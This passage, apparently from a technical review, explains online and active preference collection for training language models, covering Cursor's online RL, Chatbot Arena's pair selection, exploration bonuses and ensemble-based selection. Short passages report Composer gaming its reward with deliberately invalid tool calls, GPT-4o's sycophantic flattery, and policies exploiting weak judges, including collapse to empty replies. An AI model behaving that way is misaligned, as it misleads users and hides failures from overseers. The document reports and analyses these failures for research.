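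Closeness to the policy explained more. In a final experiment, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model than when both came from later policies. Increasing the contrast between the two responses did not help by itself. The original datasets were also hard to improve on. The researchers point out that the starting model had been fine-tuned on the responses in these datasets, so they were already close to what it would write.

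This supports collecting comparisons from the current policy, even if the judge hasn't been updated since training began. It doesn't show how large the benefit is for today's much larger models, or when people are the judges. The researchers also found that the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Fresh responses reduce distribution shift for the policy, but a judge that never gets new labels is still subject to it.

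### One judge's mistakes, repeated

A strong language model can judge comparisons about as accurately as a volunteer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to spend three to five minutes checking each of 160 comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with these experts 76% to 81% of the time, and volunteers on the website did so 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one of the two sets of comparisons and 90% on the other.

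Labels from one model can be less useful than equally accurate labels from several people. If nine people each have a 75% chance of judging a pair correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 95% of the time. Asking one model nine times gives no such benefit if it makes the same mistake every time. People share biases too, as Ziegler and colleagues found when their labellers rewarded copied sentences, but labels from a single model all have the same biases.

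Weaker judges can be wrong in a consistent direction. In *RLHF Workflow*, an eight-billion-parameter model simply prompted to pick the better response was right on 94% of ordinary chat comparisons but only 44% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Training the model on comparisons raised its accuracy on the hard ones to about 65%.

A small bias can also grow during training. The correlation between length and score in their reward model was only 0.06, compared with 0.19 in another public model. Yet their final policy wrote much longer responses than the fine-tuned model. Each round picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from several samples, so a weak preference for length could affect the result many times. The researchers also tested a version that subtracted a length penalty from the score.

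*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO with several judges and with policies of up to seven billion parameters. One judge, a small reward model based on DeBERTa, was deliberately weak. Policies trained on its labels often beat the starting model more than 90% of the time according to that judge, but their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than ten percentage points. Stronger judges led to less extreme trade-offs. A rising win rate is therefore poor evidence of improvement when the judge that measures it also supplied the training labels.

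### Learning from accepted suggestions

Product users supply judgments even faster than contractors, and their judgments concern real tasks. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

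These reactions are not comparisons in the usual sense, because the user sees one suggestion and takes it or leaves it. The engineers turn that choice into a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion is worth

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average. The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and by showing nothing when it is below. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

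Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, which changes the policy in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does and *R* is the reward. The average is over the current policy's actions, so users' reactions to an older version's suggestions no longer give a correct estimate. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. In September 2025, rolling one out and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

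The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

These systems also need a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejected if the programmer spends longer than that considering it.

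Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. Cursor reported small improvements from its own test with users. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

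Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. This gave it some control over which of its failures entered the training data, a problem that doesn't arise when a contractor judges every response on a list. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write, and Cursor changed the reward to fix this.

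Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when the model stops being useful. Catching them this way depends on the company measuring the right reactions. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

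### Thumbs-up data in a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

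In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks, and it also named the model's memory of past conversations as a factor in some cases.

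The checks before release missed the problem partly because they resembled the training signal. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

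OpenAI doesn't say whether it collected the clicks continuously or whether they were about the version it was training, so the case is evidence about the quality of users' reactions, not the speed of collection. Collecting the same kind of feedback and training on it faster could have made the model sycophantic sooner.

People who click are also not a random sample of readers. Suppose 80% of readers are satisfied with an answer, but dissatisfied readers are four times as likely to click. Half the clicks will then be thumbs-down. A developer who knew how likely each group was to click could correct for this, but it is hard to learn what the silent readers thought. Collecting more clicks makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this bias.

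### On-policy and still passive

Cursor's data are on-policy because the model being trained wrote the suggestions. The collection is passive because nobody chooses suggestions for what the user's reaction would reveal. The user's work determines the prompt, and the reward favours suggestions that the user is likely to accept.

This can leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose the model behaves as if users would accept only 20% of its suggestions in some rare programming language, when they would actually accept 40%. It will seldom show these suggestions, so it will get few reactions that could correct the estimate. A system that placed a value on information would show more of them for a while, even though some would annoy the user.

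Basic online DPO has the same limitation, since both responses are ordinary samples from the policy. Li and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues' method as an example of passive exploration, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) calls such methods "passively online".

### How Chatbot Arena chooses its pairs

Chatbot Arena, by contrast, chooses which pairs of models to compare based on how informative it expects the votes to be. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and either votes for the better one or says that they are tied or both bad. The site uses these votes to rank the models rather than to train them, and by January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

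The visitor chooses the prompt, but the site chooses which two models answer. In the rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed, the probability of choosing a pair of models *a* is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the margin of error for that pair:

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of votes on the pair so far and Σ̂<sub>t,a,a</sub> is the estimated variance of the results. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the rule chooses the first about eight times as often. Earlier votes therefore change which pair the next visitor compares, even if the models stay the same. This is adaptive selection without on-policy training, the reverse of Cursor's system.

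Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on about 214,000 real votes. To estimate the win rate between each pair of models to a given precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes and random pairing needed 6,800. To estimate the models' overall scores, the rule needed 16,400 votes, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random pairing. One likely reason is that every vote on a model helps to estimate its overall score, whichever opponent it faced, so the choice of pair matters less.

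Every pair keeps a known chance of selection, so the researchers can weight the votes to correct the scores for uneven sampling. They couldn't do this if the rule always picked the most uncertain pair. The site also changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

No such correction exists for who visits the site. Chiang and colleagues expected visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The rule can determine which two models a visitor sees, but not who visits or whether they check the answers.

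## Selecting for information during online training

A developer can train on fresh responses, as Cursor does, and also choose informative comparisons, as Chatbot Arena does. After each batch of labels, the developer works out which comparison would now improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues did this with video clips in 2017, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

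Developers can get more informative comparisons during training in two ways. They can sample several responses from the policy as usual and send the judge the most informative pair. Or they can add an exploration bonus to the policy's training, so that the policy generates untested kinds of responses more often.

Selecting pairs leaves the policy's objective unchanged, but the program can only choose from responses the policy writes. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response, writing sixteen responses to each of 5,000 prompts instead of two raises the chance of including one from 1% to only 8%. A bonus can make the policy more likely to write such a response, but it also rewards the policy for something other than quality.

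### Exploration bonuses

Most bonus methods build on online DPO. As Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy π maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D) + \alpha\, G(\pi)$$

where the first term is higher when the policy predicts the labels *D* well, *G* is the bonus and α sets its weight.

It is hard to find a *G* that works. Li and colleagues proved that one natural choice has no effect under the usual KL penalty. It favours reward models under which some policy could score very highly, which treats responses that nobody has judged as potentially good. But a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so adding five points to every response to a prompt raises the best possible score by five without changing the policy or any comparison between responses. With some other penalties, this *G* pulls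 the policy back toward responses that the starting model already writes often.

According to Li and colleagues, earlier bonuses worked in practice because researchers had only approximated this formula. In the simplest version they propose, training lowers the probability of responses that the starting model tends to write, which leaves more probability for rarer ones. They apply this penalty only to responses that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't make the winners less likely.

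The gains from adding a bonus were small on ordinary prompts. After three rounds of training, a Mistral model beat its starting version 78.4% of the time without a bonus and 79.7% to 81.0% with one, depending on the form of the bonus. The gains were larger on mathematics problems that the starting model seldom solved. For these, the researchers started with 17,000 training problems and removed about 5,000 that the model could solve within two attempts. The share of AIME 2025 competition problems solved within sixteen attempts rose from 23% with DPO to 28% or 29% with a bonus. Exploration should help most when good answers exist but the policy rarely produces them.

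However, a response can also be rare because it is nonsense, so its rarity under the starting model doesn't show whether judging it would improve the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues have a different objection. The earlier bonuses are averages over what the current policy would write, and these are hard to estimate from a limited set of past comparisons. If a few unlucky labels make an unusual kind of answer look bad, the policy soon stops writing it, and the mistake can last for many rounds. Their own bonus uses a margin of error that they calculate from the past comparisons:

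$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

Here ψ is the vector of differences between two responses' features, and γ sets the scale. *V* is the sum of the outer products ψψ<sup>⊤</sup> from all earlier comparisons, plus a constant for each feature.

Suppose the features are the numbers of correct facts and caveats, and the constant is 1. Suppose also that the responses in each of 99 earlier comparisons differed by one correct fact but had the same number of caveats. *V* is then 100 for facts and 1 for caveats. A difference of one fact has a margin of 0.1γ. A difference of one caveat has a margin of γ, ten times as large, because no earlier comparison tested the effect of caveats.

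The researchers add this margin to the response's DPO score and put the sum through the Bradley–Terry curve. The bonus has the strongest effect where the sum is zero, because the curve is steepest there. For a response whose score has fallen to −2, the bonus has a weight of 0.25 if the margin is 2 and 0.10 if the margin is 0. The bonus therefore mainly raises the probability of poorly tested responses that the policy has started to make less likely.

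This only partly answers the objection. Sampling new responses to calculate the bonus would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues calculate it on responses they have already collected. The bonus can keep a response's probability from falling too early, but it can't directly reward a response the policy has never generated.

After three rounds with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the judge, their method scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1 for online DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier bonus they tested. In a programming experiment, where the program that passed more tests won the comparison, their method solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for online DPO. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

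### Choosing from a hundred responses

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested ways of selecting pairs while keeping the policy fixed. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the program chose two for a judge to compare. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, and it picked the winner at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. These choices were used only to train another reward model.

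The labels came in batches of 32. To measure progress, the researchers had the learned reward model pick its favourite from 100 new responses, and the judge compared this with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. They tested four ways of choosing pairs:

- **Passive exploration** takes two ordinary samples.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with high predicted scores and ignores uncertainty.
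- **Infomax** takes the pair with the highest variance in an ensemble's predictions.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes its favourite response. It then draws members at random until it finds one with a different favourite.

The ensemble consisted of ten small networks, called heads, that used the same frozen language model. Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000 labels using about a tenth as many, and its advantage grew with the number of labels. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind.

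An example with four heads and four responses shows what can go wrong with infomax.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The heads' predictions differ most for C and D. Two heads give C a 95% chance of beating D, and the other two give it 5%. Infomax therefore selects C and D for the judge to compare, although all four heads score both of them below A and B. The judge's answer won't help to decide between A and B, because one of the heads that score C above D scores A above B, and the other scores B above A. Double Thompson sampling always selects A and B, since every head scores one of them highest.

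This is the snorkelling problem again. Double Thompson sampling avoids much of it, with little computation, by asking only about responses that might be the best. The method takes the decision into account, though it doesn't calculate how much an answer would improve it.

These results are much better than the ones Gleave and Irving got with human labels in 2022. One reason may be that Dwaracherla and colleagues could choose from the 4,950 pairs that 100 responses make, while Gleave and Irving's program chose from 16 comparisons at a time. The heads may also have been more varied than Gleave and Irving's models, because a penalty kept each head close to its own random starting point.

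Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested whether the heads' disagreement was meaningful by having the ensemble predict several related answers together. Suppose two judges compare the same pair. A single model that gives the first response a 50% chance of being chosen also gives the judges a 50% chance of agreeing. Two equally plausible heads that predict 90% and 10% give them an 82% chance of agreeing, because under either head both judges will probably choose the same response. The ensemble was much better than a single model at predicting related answers together, but about equally good at predicting single answers.

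### Four versions of one training system

Two years later, Asghari and colleagues trained the policy as well. They started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences served as the judge. They compared four versions of the system, each using batches of 64 prompts.

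| Version | Source of the responses | Pair shown to the judge | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Two random samples | After every 400 batches, by retraining both from their starting points |
| Online | Current policy | Two of sixteen samples, at random | After every batch |
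| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of sixteen on which 100 reward heads disagree most | After every batch |

The information-directed version did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000. The two versions also differ in where the responses came from and how often the models changed, so selection alone doesn't explain the tenfold reduction in labels.

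Comparing the online and information-directed versions nearly isolates the effect of pair selection, because they differ mainly in which pair the judge sees. The researchers plotted the two versions separately but gave a ratio only for the comparison with offline training.

Some differences between the versions remain. The information-directed version uses a more complex network for its main reward estimate, although the researchers found that this network did not help the other versions. The policy also trains on the pairs that the judge saw, as well as on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so the choice of pairs affects the policy both directly and through the reward model. The researchers developed each version by trial and error, so they may have tuned some better than others.

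The 100 heads use a different method to stay varied. Each one adds two small networks to the main reward estimate, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The trained network can cancel out the random one where there are many labels, so the heads agree there, but the random differences remain where labels are few.

The researchers illustrate selection with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A judge's choice within the lowest-variance pair would give almost no information about the right answer.

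These examples come from heads that had not yet seen any labels. The heads' disagreement can't reflect gaps in the data, so at this stage the rule mainly finds responses that the language model represents differently. This is useful because it avoids near-duplicates. However, none of the four versions tests how much of the gain a simpler rule could achieve by picking the two most dissimilar responses.

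The selection rule is essentially infomax, which had underperformed in 2024. Asghari and colleagues don't discuss the change, but a plausible explanation is that the policy is now learning. In 2024 it never changed, so it kept writing poor responses like C and D in the example. A policy that is learning writes fewer of them, so more of the remaining disagreement concerns responses that it might give to users.

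Continuous updating also needed a fix of its own. According to the researchers, earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. In their system, each response in a pair changes the policy with a strength of

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where *p* is the predicted chance that the response wins and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. If *p* is 0.7 for one response and 0.3 for the other, the strengths without ε are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge prevented the decline without requiring a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues don't say why, but it may work by limiting how much probability moves away from the sampled responses to ones that nobody has judged.

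### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to reach a factor of about 1,000 with a million labels. They did not measure this. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each version,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where *n* is the number of labels and *a* and *b* are constants, and then extended the curves. The projection says that the offline version would need a billion labels to match the information-directed version's performance with a million. A billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

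The projected saving depends heavily on the two values of *b*. It grows from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if *b* is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version as for the offline one. If this ratio were 10% smaller, the projected saving would be about 430.

The formula also assumes that both versions would eventually win almost every comparison with the starting model. In the 2024 experiments, all the curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. The saving will be smaller than projected if the information-directed curve levels off early, but if the offline curve levels off first, offline training may never catch up, however many labels it uses.

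The system also selected responses to each prompt but didn't select the prompts themselves. It therefore used as many labels on a familiar type of request as on an equally common type for which the reward model was inaccurate. Selecting prompts too might save more labels.

### An experiment in which random pairs did as well

Oh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about selection. They trained four models with online DPO, ran each experiment with three random seeds, and used judges ranging from the weak DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5. The table gives some of the win rates against the starting model, as judged by the same judge that supplied the labels.

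| Task | Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama, 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver, a safety reward model | Gemma, 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama, 3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen, 1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
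| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen, 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy that the researchers report. Some averages vary so much between seeds that this count is only a rough guide, but it gives no sign of a consistent benefit from selection.

With selection, one cycle of choosing a query and updating the policy also took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, because the program had to generate and score extra candidates.

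Gemma-2B, the weak model in the third row, benefited most clearly. When it trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as the judge and by 12.4 with DeBERTa, but its accuracy hardly changed when it trained on selected pairs. The results for random pairs varied greatly between seeds, and a collapse in one of the three runs would be enough to produce the average drop with Beaver.

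The researchers describe one of these collapses, in which Gemma's responses averaged 206 characters at the start and were all empty by step 500. Beaver still rated the model above its starting version more than 70% of the time, presumably because an empty reply can't do any harm. Asghari and colleagues also measured progress with the judge that had supplied their labels. They published sample responses but no scores on independent benchmarks, which could reveal a loss of other abilities.

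Selecting pairs did not reliably prevent collapse either. On general instructions with Skywork as the judge, Gemma lost more than nine points whether the pairs were random or selected. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

### Why the two results may differ

Oh and colleagues first rank prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, then select the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward.

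Entropy measures how varied the policy's wording is. A request for a poem allows many responses, so its entropy is high even if the policy already writes the kind of poem people like. The formula also sums the uncertainty over all the words in a response, so it favours prompts with long answers.

The implicit reward gives each response a single score, with no ensemble to estimate its uncertainty. A large gap between two scores means training has already made one response more likely relative to the other. If the judge also prefers that response, DPO learns little from the pair, so the rule may have picked many pairs that barely changed the policy.

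A policy that changes less has less opportunity to improve or collapse, which could explain both the lower win rates and some of the avoided collapses. This explanation fits the results with the three GPT-5 judges on general instructions, where the policy trained on selected pairs won only 49% to 52% of its comparisons with the starting model.

*CoAct* (2026) describes the opposite second step for the recipe. In that version, after finding prompts with high entropy, the program takes the pairs whose outcome the model predicts with the *least* certainty. Testing that version might give a different result, although it could also select many near ties.

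An equally important difference is that online DPO has no separate reward model, so a label affects the policy only through the pair it describes. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the reward model learns from the label and then scores many other responses. After each batch, the policy also trains on 64 more prompts, all unlabeled. A more informative label can therefore improve the policy's responses to prompts the judge never saw. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline training but wasn't competitive with their online version.

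The amount and variety of data may matter too. Oh and colleagues drew 10,000 examples for each task from public datasets of dialogue and instructions, while Asghari and colleagues had twenty times as many prompts on a wide range of subjects. In the 2024 experiments, the advantage of selection grew as labels accumulated.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Running both selection rules in both training systems would be a good start. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on two data sources and models of up to seven billion parameters. Their results are good evidence against that method in online DPO, but weak evidence against choosing pairs by a reward model's uncertainty.

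The difference in running time also depends on the system. Asghari and colleagues' online version generates sixteen responses per prompt whether or not it selects the pair, and the extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Even a slow method could be worthwhile if people supply the labels. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds in Oh and colleagues' cycle cost about 14 cents, compared with about 60 cents for a person's judgment. The same delay is much harder to justify with a cheap automated judge.

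### Other laboratories, human judges and products

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at ETH Zurich, also found that selection helped in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open models respond to each prompt and used an ensemble of reward heads to choose one pair of responses for a language model to judge. They trained the reward model on each batch before choosing the next. Data chosen by their best methods matched or beat datasets that other researchers had built with fixed rules, using as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

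The responses came from a fixed group of models, not from a policy in training, so this is not a replication of Asghari and colleagues' result. The best methods also had a different aim: they selected pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other, while allowing for uncertainty in the scores. These pairs led to better reward models and policies than infomax did, although it should be easier to predict which response would be preferred.

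To explain this, Melikidze and colleagues hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either of them is. Their results also suggest that choosing pairs with a large gap can work. Oh and colleagues may have had less success because they measured the gap with the policy's own probabilities and drew all their candidates from one small model.

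In all of these language-model experiments, the labels came from reward models, other language models or tests of computer code. Some of the simulated judges were deliberately inconsistent. Dwaracherla and colleagues' judge gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, but its errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learned reward model was also based on. Human judges get tired, misread instructions and repeat the same mistakes, and a program that looks for surprising answers may collect their errors.

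People are also slower. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take about 313 batches. If 64 people worked at the same time and each comparison took five minutes, the labeling would take 26 hours of continuous work, or longer if anyone held up a batch. A team that buys labels in weekly deliveries would need much larger batches, and Asghari and colleagues did not test how much of the benefit would remain at that size.

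Outsiders would find it hard to repeat their experiment exactly, because the prompts come from an internal collection and the researchers write that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. Oh and colleagues have released their code, as have Melikidze and colleagues, so others can test those methods more easily.

Google DeepMind routinely uses the same collection of prompts to train models after pretraining, so the prompts are realistic. This is not evidence that any Google product learns from comparisons chosen this way.
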